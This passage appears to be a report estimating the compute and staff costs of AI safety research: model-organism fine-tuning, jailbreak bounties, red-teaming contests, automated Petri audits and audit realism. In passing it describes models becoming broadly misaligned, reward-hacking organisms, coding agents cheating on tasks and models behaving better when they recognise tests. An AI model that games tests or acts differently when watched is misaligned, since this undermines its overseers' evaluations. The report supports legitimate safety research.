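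### Whether a small organism is enough

Small models are good enough for studying some flaws but may not develop others. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, which had 235 and 671 billion parameters. Across all 12 models and GPT-4o, the effect tended to be stronger in larger models (the correlation with size was 0.67). A team that used only an 8-billion-parameter model could have concluded that fine-tuning on insecure code does not cause emergent misalignment.

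The choice of training data can matter more than model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, including one with 4 billion parameters, although the effect still grew with size. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with three seeds, using a recipe that Turner and colleagues had published in 2025. Training on bad medical advice made 15% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, and training on risky financial advice made 17% misaligned.

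Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The most susceptible was a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral, with an average shift of 0.57 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.31 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.20. These results don't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose consistent cases were all above 200 billion parameters.

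A cheap model organism can give misleading results. In the same comparison, Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had little effect on its unusual architecture, since their adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. The model may be just as vulnerable as the others to a different kind of training.

Nutter and colleagues tested grafting on models of several sizes. The table shows how decisively three of these models preferred some things to others, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after training on synthetic documents.

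| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Grafting did less damage than ordinary training to all three models, so the smallest model was enough to show which method was better. It was a poor guide to the amount of damage, because Qwen3-14B lost 32 points under ordinary training and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 11, though the DeepSeek result comes from one behaviour and one seed.

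It makes sense to develop an organism on a small model, then repeat the main result on a large one. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) notes that such comparisons are relatively cheap, because toy experiments, organisms and alignment training all use supervised fine-tuning. Yet teams often economise on the large model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one at 70 billion, citing compute constraints.

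Its reward-hacking organisms, which learned to cheat on tasks, were 70-billion-parameter models trained for ten passes on about 1,000 examples. At 500 tokens per example, training with another random seed would cost $2.43, so the number of seeds was probably limited by the chips available or the cost of the later experiments. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1 for three hours on 24 H100s would cost $180. If a researcher needed a week to get the model running across three servers, that would add $5,800 in staff time.

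## Red-teaming by people and by machines

The compute-to-staff ratio of red-teaming depends mainly on whether a person or a machine does the searching. A person who makes 20 attempts an hour, each with 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, uses $1.60 of Fable 5.2 tokens, about 1% of what the hour of work costs. An automated audit costs about a dollar and takes almost no staff time apart from checking the result.

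### Hired testers

The closest published rates for hired testers come from computer security, where penetration testers try to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) assumes that a junior tester bills $150 an hour. Employing a tester can cost less than paying this hourly rate. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) cites average US pay of $125,034 a year, which comes to $19,100 a month with benefits and the usual allowances, or $127 per hour worked.

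Suppose a lab hires five contractors for two weeks to red-team a new model. Their 400 hours cost $60,000, and their attempts use $640 worth of tokens. A researcher spends the same two weeks briefing them and checking their reports, which costs another $12,500. The total is $73,100, or 2.9 researcher-months, and the compute-to-staff ratio is 0.009. If the team confirms ten distinct problems, finding each one costs $7,300.

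### Anthropic's bounty

A bounty pays testers for what they find instead of for their time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran to test classifiers, which are models that screen another model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets a guarded model to answer nearly every question in a forbidden area. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 took part.

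The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 each. At $165 an hour, their time was worth $779,000, or 31 researcher-months (21 to 49). Anthropic probably paid much less, since even ten full prizes would have cost $150,000, about a fifth of the value of the time.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, so the bounty suggests only a minimum cost for finding one. If these testers could find one every 1,570 hours on average, they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Finding a universal jailbreak of that system would therefore probably have cost at least $260,000 in testers' time, or $178,000 using the low estimate of the hours. A more skilled group might have needed less.

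### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

Contests attract more people and usually set easier targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming competitions, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

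The prize pool was $171,800, or 6.9 researcher-months. That is about ten cents per attempt and $2.77 per success.

The organisers also had staff and compute costs. Writing and testing the 44 scenarios would add $58,000 if each took a day of staff time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the contest, had list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, 1.8 million attempts would cost $40,500 if each used 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Together, these additions raise the cost per success to $4.36. If prizes count as staff costs, the compute-to-staff ratio is 0.18.

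The contestants' work was worth far more than the organisers paid for it. If each attempt took one minute, they worked 30,000 hours, which would be worth $4.95 million at the reference rate of $165 an hour, or $80 per success. The prizes came to less than $6 an hour. These estimates are rough, since some entrants may have used scripts and many amateurs could not earn the reference rate.

Running a contest repeatedly spreads the cost of building it over several rounds. Gray Swan held six rounds of a later contest between the end of 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. In November 2026, Reflection was also sponsoring a larger three-week bounty with other labs, which further divides the cost among the sponsors.

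### Automated audits

In automated red-teaming, one model (the prober) talks to the model under test (the target), and a third model (the judge) grades the conversation. The number of tokens is:

- Tokens ≈ attempts × turns × (prober + target + judge tokens per turn)

Each model's cost is then its tokens multiplied by its own prices. A judge usually reads the finished conversation only once, so its tokens per turn are its total tokens divided by the number of turns.

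With Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the prober, which Petri calls the auditor, then invents the user and the situation and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured average of 717,000 tokens per Petri run, apparently for one pass through eight scenarios. The table prices such a run at Fable 5.2's rates, with an assumed split between the target's input and output tokens.

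| Role | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 150,000 | 306,000 | 11,000 | $1.70 |
| Target | 90,000 | 0 | 21,000 | $1.56 |
| Judge | 63,000 | 62,000 | 14,000 | $1.08 |
| Total | 303,000 | 368,000 | 46,000 | $4.34 |

On average, a scenario costs 54 cents and uses 90,000 tokens, or 3,000 tokens per turn if every conversation lasted 30 turns. The auditor uses 65% of the tokens but accounts for 39% of the cost, because most of its input is cached.

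Audits of frontier models cost more. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports $0.80 to $1.50 per audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, although Sonnet's prices for fresh input and output are less than half Fable's. Gautam's team ran small models on local machines, and those models probably wrote shorter conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ignored cache discounts for most of their experiments, so their figures are somewhat high.

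Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 seeds with two different auditors, which produced 362 transcripts, and three judges scored each transcript. At $0.80 to $1.50 per audit, the transcripts and one judge would cost $290 to $540. Ahlqvist and colleagues estimate that re-scoring their own transcripts with two strong models cost $9,000 to $17,000, or about $1.20 to $2.30 per transcript. At that rate, the other two judges would bring the full assessment of one model to between $740 and $1,390, about the cost of half a day to a day of a researcher's time.

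### Paying for realism

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues used extra compute to make audits harder to recognise. At each turn, the auditor drafted several messages, and copies of the target model criticised the drafts and picked the most realistic one. This raised the cost of an audit to between $19 and $34, more than 20 times the ordinary cost.

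The researchers then asked the target model to compare each audit with a real conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit more realistic than the real conversation 26% of the time, up from 10% for ordinary audits. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2% to 7%. Spending a similar amount on longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30, uncovered more worrying behaviour but improved realism less. The better choice depends on whether a team worries more about missing bad behaviour or about models that behave well only in tests.

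Small software errors can waste a lot of money at this scale. The elaborate audits of Sonnet 4.6 cost $34 each, about twice what they should have, because the program wrote the shared transcript to the cache again for each comparison instead of storing it once per turn.

The reported experiments cost about $204,000 at list prices, as much as eight researcher-months. Roughly half of that went to producing transcripts and half to grading and comparing them. Earlier versions and pilot runs that the paper does not report cost another $32,000. If the nine authors averaged three months each, staff time cost $675,000, and the compute-to-staff ratio was 0.35 with the unreported runs included. The ratio would be higher if trainees did much of the work.

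### From attempts to confirmed findings

Cost per attempt is a poor guide to the cost of finding a problem. Most attempts fail, and someone has to confirm that each apparent success is real, judge how serious it is and remove duplicates.

When real problems are rare, audits and their false alarms can raise the cost of a finding more than a thousandfold. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent that checks whether a customer's fine-tuning job secretly trains a model to be harmful. An audit takes about 24 turns and costs $1. In a test with 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones, the best version caught 56.2% of the harmful cases and raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. Each correct detection therefore cost $2.89.

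In real use, harmful jobs would be much rarer. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, auditing 1,000 jobs would cost $1,000 and produce about ten false alarms, with a 56% chance of catching the harmful one. The audits alone would cost about $1,800 for each harmful job caught. If a person spent an hour on each alarm, checking would add $1,740 to the $1,000, and each confirmed case would cost about $4,900.

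Large searches for software bugs have the same problem. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) examines Anthropic's account of a search with Claude Mythos Preview, in which 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen bugs. The run that found the best-known bug cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each reported bug cost at most $417 to $833 in compute. Paying an expert for one day to confirm a bug would cost more, at $1,320.

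| Search | Cost per attempt | Cost per finding | Staff checking included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contest (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*), prizes only | $0.10 | $2.77 | No |
| Fine-tuning audits (Egler and colleagues), test set | $1 | $2.89 | No |
| Fine-tuning audits, one harmful job in 1,000 | $1 | $4,900 | Yes, one hour per alarm |
| Software bugs (*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*) | Under $20 | At most $417–$833 | No |

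Better scaffolding can reduce the number of false findings. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* reports that, on a deliberately vulnerable practice network, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.63 per confirmed finding with a purpose-built scaffold and $8.26 without one, partly because the model without the scaffold spent tokens on weaknesses that did not exist. With the scaffold, the older Opus 4.6 cost $2.68 per finding but found 27 weaknesses, compared with 31 for Opus 4.8, so the four additional findings cost about $10 each.

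Removing duplicates can also shrink the count of findings. After the agent contest, the organisers used a stricter automated judge to filter the 62,000 successes, then kept up to five for each combination of model and task. This left 4,700, or $37 in prizes each. With 22 models and 44 tasks, the most they could have kept was 4,840, so the total mostly reflects the limit they chose and is not a count of distinct weaknesses.

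Checking transcripts by hand soon costs more than running the audits. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice assistant. Having three people rate 100 conversations takes 35 hours of work, worth $5,800, while automated judges cost a few dollars. At ten minutes each, reading all 362 transcripts from a Petri assessment would cost about $10,000, at least seven times as much as the computing. Reading only the tenth that the judges rated worst would cost $1,000.

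This saving depends on the judges detecting serious failures. Gautam and colleagues compared judges of different sizes, with GPT-5 as the reference. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, can save a few cents per transcript, but it rated 44% of the serious failures as minor or as passes. Models with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time.

Some audits also fail because the auditor makes a mistake or gets stuck in a loop, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises dropping or rerunning these. An unexpected success can take expensive staff time to explain. One report in Anthropic's bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the software around the classifiers. If two engineers had spent a week tracing the fault, their time would have cost $11,600.

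### Whether machines find the same problems

Success rates are a poor way to compare people with machines. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that the cost of an attempt differs greatly between the two and that human testers vary widely in skill. A better comparison would give both the same budget and count the distinct, confirmed problems each finds. Most of the available evidence is less direct and comes from neighbouring fields.

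*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* compares agents with human testers on a real network. Two versions of one agent cost $18 and $59 an hour and found similar numbers of weaknesses. They investigated several leads at once, which people cannot easily do, but raised more false alarms than the people did. The best human testers were more likely to build on a first success. In one case, the agent reported a minor weakness and moved on, missing a much more serious one in the same program.

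Experts miss things too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used models to look for errors in AI benchmarks. It reports that all five models caught an undocumented step in one task's reference solution that experts had overlooked.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that manual red-teaming remains critical for discovering new kinds of weakness. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that automation covers more ground but lacks the context to recognise real-world harm. Practitioners seem to agree, since 11 of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. The interviews show more about whether red-teamers trust the tools than about how well the tools work, and the tools have improved since.

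Different automated searches also find different problems. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, three of the four models behaved worse on average and GPT-5.5 behaved better. The kinds of misbehaviour also changed: Sonnet 4.6, for example, more often went along with harmful requests buried in routine work. A team that runs only one kind of audit may therefore miss problems that it could find with another kind for a few hundred dollars more.

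Anthropic says that testing a hypothesis with Petri takes only minutes of hands-on work, but that the most valuable uses combine Petri's scores with careful reading of transcripts. The company also revised the existing seed instructions by hand for the second version.

### Free access for outside testers

Model developers often give outside testers free access, so the testers' budgets do not include the cost of tokens. For human testers, this cost is small. At $1.60 an hour, the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's bounty would have used $7,600 worth of tokens, 1% of the value of the testers' time. Some testers may use the free access for other purposes. In a later programme, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who might not have been red-teaming.

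Free access can hide almost the whole cost of automated testing. A university group that received $204,000 in credits for a project like Ahlqvist's could report spending nothing on compute, although that amount would pay for a doctoral student for 19 months.

Red-teamers cannot always buy access to a model at a list price. The 2025 agent contest included unreleased models, which only their developers could provide. Meridian Labs warns that even for public models, providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. An outside team may therefore have to spend staff time negotiating access before it can run a one-dollar audit.

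## Whole projects: the four methods side by side

A typical project using one of the four methods spends 3 to 10 cents on compute for every dollar of staff time, and the largest projects spend 20 to 60 cents. These estimates include the pilots, failed runs and abandoned designs that papers usually leave out.

### The project multiplier

The project multiplier is a project's total compute divided by the compute of the runs reported in its paper. A multiplier of 2 means the team used as much compute on unreported runs as on reported ones.

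NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asks authors to disclose whether a project needed more compute than the reported experiments, according to the checklist printed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Many papers say they needed more but don't say how much. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* mentions cancelled jobs, relaunches and extra seeds without giving a total. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* leaves exploratory runs out of its total, although its authors tuned learning rates by hand.

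A few projects give enough detail to calculate a multiplier. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used 100 A100-hours for preliminary work and 500 hours for other experiments. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, took about ten days on four older GPUs, plus a week of preliminary experiments. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the unreported runs for the original experiments used roughly as much compute as the main runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained classifiers to spot unsafe prompts, used 45 of its 109 GPU-hours for the main experiment and cost $88.60 in total.

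Building a new language model usually takes more unreported work. *It's All Training* (2026) used 16,044 H100-hours to develop a synthetic training dataset, but the final version took only 6,145 of them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) found that development took 82.2% of the compute behind Olmo 3, a family of open models. An earlier paper from the same institute, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), found that development added about 50% to the impact of training, for a total of about 1.5 times the impact of training alone.

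*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on the logs of 3,534 training runs for the speech model Moshi. Training the final models took less than 4% of the compute. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablations, which test a design by changing or removing one part at a time. If all of these count as reported runs, the multiplier is about 6.7. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and most of the rest went to design and tuning. Novelty made a large difference. The main speech model took about 40 times the compute of its final training run, compared with 6.5 times for the more conventional language model it was built on.

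| Project | Work | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Automated audits | At least 1.2 |
| *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* | Sparse coding | 1.2 |
| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | Sparse autoencoders | 1.7 |
| *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* | Fine-tuning agents | 2 |
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | Fine-tuning classifiers | Up to 2.4 |
| *It's All Training* | Synthetic training data | 2.6 |
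| Morrison | New language models | 5.6 |
| López-Rauhut and colleagues | New speech model | 6.7 |

Most safety projects adapt existing models, so the upper rows are probably the better guide. But those rows come from teams that kept good records, and teams that lost track of their failed runs may have higher multipliers.

Idle machines can raise the multiplier further. Reserving eight H100s for a month costs $14,600. If a project's logs show only 1,100 GPU-hours, which would cost $2,750 at the hourly rate, the team paid 5.3 times the cost estimated from its logs.

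### Staff time per project

Multiplying the number of authors by the length of a project can greatly overstate staff time. The contribution statement from Ahlqvist and colleagues lists two people who led the work, two who supervised, four who advised and one who improved the grading software. Suppose the two leads worked full-time for six months, the software took two months, each supervisor gave half a day a week and each adviser gave two hours a week. The total is then about 16 researcher-months, compared with 27 under the earlier assumption of three months for each of the nine authors.

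Fellowships give a rough idea of how long a small project takes. The Anthropic Fellows Program provides four months of full-time research, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, and Anthropic says that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers. If each of those fellows wrote one paper alone, each paper took at most five fellow-months, including the time of fellows who produced none. Joint papers take more fellow-months each.

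MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gives fellows 12 weeks. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow who worked with one teammate in early 2026 describes spending about five of those weeks exploring ideas before choosing a project. Together, the two fellows' 12 weeks add up to 5.5 calendar months. Most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some hours at weekends, so the labour came to at least eight months at ordinary working hours.

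Writing new test tasks takes much longer. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reports at least 1,000 hours of human labour to build 130 web-search tasks and their automatic graders. That is 7.7 hours per task, and $165,000 or 6.6 researcher-months in total, not counting time spent analysing results.

### Low, middle and high cases

The table below uses multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 2.6 for the low, middle and high cases, unless a project has its own reported multiplier. GPU-hours are priced as before, and API bills are as reported. Researcher-months are estimates from the evidence above, with a range for each.

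For sparse autoencoders, the low case is *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which takes about 180 H100-hours to reproduce. The middle case is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, at 1,100 H200-hours, and the high case is Gemma Scope.

The cheapest of the agentic evaluations is *Risky-Bench* (2026), which ran seven agents about 1,000 times each for an estimated $1,500. Its own token counts and prices imply about $2,430, so even reported compute costs can be uncertain. The most expensive is *SpecBench* (2026), which tested whether coding agents cheat on long tasks and cost $38,904. Codex accounted for $30,192 of that, at $51 per run compared with $3.21 for Claude Code.

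For model organisms, the low case is *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which used about 1,000 hours on A100s and slower A40s. The high case is *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which studies how one model can pick up another's traits from unrelated-looking data. It involved about 10,000 experiments of just under an hour each, and the paper's estimated total is 12,000 GPU-hours, including exploratory and failed work. Pricing every hour as an H100-hour somewhat overstates the cost, because some of the chips were A100s.

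AuditBench is the middle case, and testing its organisms probably cost more than building them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an investigator agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs. Each run generated 25,000 tokens with Claude Haiku 4.5, which would be 12.5 cents of output at list price. If input cost the same amount, the runs cost $2,900. The team also ran Petri with 106 seeds on every model, which adds $4,700 at 80 cents per audit. With the $3,500 for building the organisms, the total is $11,100. Six of the 11 authors were fellows. If they averaged three months each and the five Anthropic staff worked on it half a day a week for four months, the project took 20 researcher-months.

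For red-teaming, the low case is the two-week exercise with five contractors described earlier. The middle case assumes ten automated searches like the one in *AgenticRed* (2026), which ran on three GPUs for five days and cost $500 to $1,000. The high case is Ahlqvist and colleagues' work on realistic audits.

The remaining case, *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows the full calculation. It tests whether agents can find planted bugs in 40 software libraries. The main runs cost $2,288 in API fees, and runs added after peer review cost about $1,750, for a total of $4,038. This total excludes problem design, screening, pilots and a discarded version of the prompt.

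PBT-Bench screened each candidate problem by trying it once on two models, which cost less than $1.90 per problem. In *EnactToM* (2026), another benchmark, only about one in 13 generated tasks was kept, which raised the cost from $0.74 per task generated to $9.70 per task kept. If PBT-Bench discarded tasks at the same rate, screening 1,300 candidates to get 100 would have cost about $2,400, which alone gives a multiplier of 1.6. A multiplier of 2 also allows for the pilots and the discarded prompt.

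- Total compute: $4,038 × 2 = $8,076
- Writing tasks: 100 × 7.7 hours × $165 = $127,000, or 5.1 researcher-months
- Software, analysis and writing the paper: 4 researcher-months (assumed)
- Staff cost: 9 × $25,000 = $225,000
- Compute-to-staff ratio: $8,076 ÷ $225,000 = 0.036

| Method and case | Reported compute | Multiplier | Total compute | Researcher-months (range) | Ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
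| Sparse autoencoders, low | $450 | 1.2 | $540 | 4 (2–6) | 0.005 (0.004–0.011) |
| Sparse autoencoders, middle | $2,750 | 2 | $5,500 | 8 (5–12) | 0.028 (0.018–0.044) |
| Sparse autoencoders, high | $110,000 | 2.6 | $286,000 | 30 (15–40) | 0.38 (0.29–0.76) |
| Agentic evaluation, low | $1,500 | 1.2 | $1,800 | 6 (3–9) | 0.012 (0.008–0.024) |
| Agentic evaluation, middle | $4,038 | 2 | $8,076 | 9 (6–14) | 0.036 (0.023–0.054) |
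| Agentic evaluation, high | $38,904 | 2.6 | $101,000 | 12 (8–20) | 0.34 (0.20–0.51) |
| Model organisms, low | $830 | 1.2 | $1,000 | 4 (2–6) | 0.010 (0.007–0.020) |
| Model organisms, middle | $11,100 | 2 | $22,200 | 20 (11–30) | 0.044 (0.030–0.081) |
| Model organisms, high | $25,000 | 1.2 (own) | $30,000 | 6 (4–10) | 0.20 (0.12–0.30) |
| Red-teaming, low | $640 | 1.2 | $770 | 2.9 (2–4) | 0.011 (0.008–0.015) |
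| Red-teaming, middle | $7,500 | 2 | $15,000 | 6 (4–10) | 0.10 (0.06–0.15) |
| Red-teaming, high | $204,000 | 1.16 (own) | $236,000 | 16 (12–27) | 0.59 (0.35–0.79) |

The MATS project's compute budget provides a check on these figures because it covers failed runs as well as successful ones. The two fellows had about $27,000 for compute. Dividing that by the cost of 5.5 researcher-months at the reference rate gives a ratio of 0.20, about twice the highest of the middle cases. If those months are counted as eight ordinary ones because the fellows worked long hours, the ratio falls to 0.14. The ratio may be higher than the middle cases because the fellows didn't spend the whole budget, because the middle multiplier is too low for teams that try many ideas quickly, or both.

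### What changes the order

The middle cases for sparse autoencoders, agentic evaluation and model organisms are too close to rank. Their ratios run from 0.028 to 0.044, and the uncertainty in staff time alone is larger than that spread.

Modest price changes can reorder the projects. At $3.26 per H100-hour, the median reserved rate in early November, the sparse-autoencoder project has the same ratio as PBT-Bench, which used no GPUs. Halving token prices lowers the ratio to 0.018 for the agentic evaluation and 0.023 for the model organisms, both below the ratio for the sparse autoencoders.

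Model size matters most when researchers run the model themselves. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, working on a model with 8 billion parameters costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as working on one with 1 or 2 billion. The same increase would raise the middle sparse-autoencoder case to between 0.07 and 0.08. The choice of model has a comparable effect in an API-based evaluation. PBT-Bench's main runs cost an average of 48 cents per attempt, while runs with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same software cost $1.25.

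Repeating runs can raise a project's ratio of compute cost to staff cost the most, because it multiplies the compute and adds little staff time. Running everything in PBT-Bench nine times instead of three would raise its ratio to 0.11, above that of the middle red-teaming case. The high model-organism case is expensive only because of its 10,000 runs, which cost about $2.50 each.

Pay doesn't affect the order of the four methods if the same employer does all the work, because it changes every ratio by the same factor. Differences in pay between employers can reverse the order of two methods. For example, the middle red-teaming project would have a ratio of 0.02 at Anthropic with equity included, while the middle sparse-autoencoder project would have a ratio of 0.07 if doctoral students did it.

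### When compute costs more than staff

None of the 12 cases has a ratio above 1 at the reference rates, but some plausible projects would:

- One researcher spends four months comparing six models on PaperBench, with three repeats. The compute costs $171,000 and the researcher $100,000, for a ratio of 1.7 before any pilots.
- A team whose members cost $10,600 a month, the estimate for a doctoral student, repeats the work on realistic audits. The ratio is 1.4.
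- A group without its own disks trains a suite the size of Gemma Scope. Storing the activations in the cloud at list price brings the ratio to 0.98 after one month and 1.6 after two.

The MATS fellow reports that a few colleagues doing reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 on compute in three months, which is at least 53% of the reference cost of one researcher.

Compute costs the least relative to staff, about 1% as much, when people do the red-teaming, when a team trains a few small sparse autoencoders, or when it fine-tunes small models a moderate number of times. Even if the compute estimate were ten times too low, staff would still cost far more.

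### Average ratio and marginal value

Whether to hire another researcher or spend the same money on compute depends on what each would add. The ratio only describes how a team divided its past spending, so a low ratio does not prove that the researcher is worth more.

A simple model makes the difference clear. Let C be compute spending, S staff spending, and a and b the importance of each to the results:

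- Results = Cᵃ × Sᵇ
- Value of an extra dollar of compute ÷ value of an extra dollar of staff time = (a ÷ b) ÷ (C ÷ S)

PBT-Bench's C ÷ S is 0.036. At that ratio, an extra dollar of compute adds 2.8 times as much as an extra dollar of staff time if a ÷ b is 0.1, but only 0.28 times as much if a ÷ b is 0.01. The better purchase therefore depends on a ÷ b, which nobody has measured for safety research.

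Teams sometimes run short of compute even when they spend much more on staff. Because of the cost, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) did not evaluate every combination of attack, defence and design in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing the security of groups of agents. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran some experiments on a random third of their scenarios to save money.

Such teams often can't move money between compute and salaries. Anthropic provided most of the compute for the work on realistic audits, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for three of the authors, and the UK AI Security Institute employed three more. A researcher can't spend the unused part of an API grant on a colleague's salary, so the ratio of compute to researcher costs may reflect what funders offered more than what the project needed.

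The MATS fellow's experience suggests that the value of extra compute depends on what is holding the research up. At first, the fellow ran experiments on two GPUs overnight for eight hours. Running 32 GPUs for half an hour uses the same 16 GPU-hours and costs the same $40 at the reference rate, but gives results in time to plan another experiment that day. The fellow made much faster progress this way.

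When the fellow supervised coding agents on four substantial experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws, because one person could not keep track of them all. Running two at a time worked better. For that fellow, paying for a third or fourth experiment would have been worthwhile only if another person supervised it.

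## What organisations spend on compute per researcher

In 2026, fellowships for AI safety researchers advertised compute allowances of $4,000 to $16,000 a month, often more than the fellow's stipend. At OpenAI, the median member of the research staff used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. That comes to $50,000 a month at list prices, twice the reference cost of a researcher. Both figures are high compared with the 3 to 10 cents that a typical project spends on experiments per dollar of staff time. This is partly because papers seldom count the coding agents researchers use for everyday work.

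### Fellowship allowances

Anthropic pays each fellow in its May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for compute. Over four months, the stipend comes to a little more than $65,000, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and the compute allowance to about $60,000.

MATS changed its terms twice within a year, according to its announcements *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* and *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. The summer announcement gives 12-week totals of $15,000 for the stipend and $12,000 for compute. The table shows these totals divided by three.

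| Programme | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute ÷ stipend | Compute ÷ $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | $16,700 | $15,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical tracks | $6,400 | Up to $8,000 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 | 2.5 | 0.64 |

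Dividing compute spending by the stipend alone overstates compute relative to the full cost of a fellow. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, which together with a desk might cost $6,000 a month. Half a day a week from a mentor on METR's pay would add $4,400, and a share of a research manager's time perhaps $2,500. With the stipend, a technical fellow then costs $19,300 a month, and the ratio of compute to researcher cost falls from 2.5 to 0.83. For an Anthropic fellow, half a day a week from an Anthropic researcher costs $11,600 a month, including equity. Adding the stipend and $2,000 for a desk and meals brings the total to $30,300 and the ratio to 0.50.

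Even these lower ratios are well above those of the typical projects described earlier. One month of Anthropic's allowance would pay for all the compute in the middle case for sparse autoencoders ($5,500), agentic evaluation ($8,076) or red-teaming ($15,000). The middle model-organism project ($22,200) would take six weeks' allowance. Only the most expensive work would take far longer to fund. The study of realistic audits used $236,000 of compute, which is almost 16 months' allowance.

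An allowance is a limit, though, and many fellows probably spend less. The two MATS fellows who shared about $27,000 in early 2026 had money left over. A programme also has to set the limit high enough for its most expensive projects. The winter allowance for technical tracks would roughly cover the $40,000 or more that some fellows in that cohort spent on reinforcement learning, but the summer allowance would not.

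### Nonprofits, public bodies and donated credits

A nonprofit's compute spending is hard to work out from its tax return. Form 990, which larger US charities file every year, has separate lines for salaries, benefits and payroll taxes, but none for compute. A charity may put its GPU rent and API bills under information technology, together with software and technical support, or under other expenses. The form also leaves out donated services, so free API credits may not appear.

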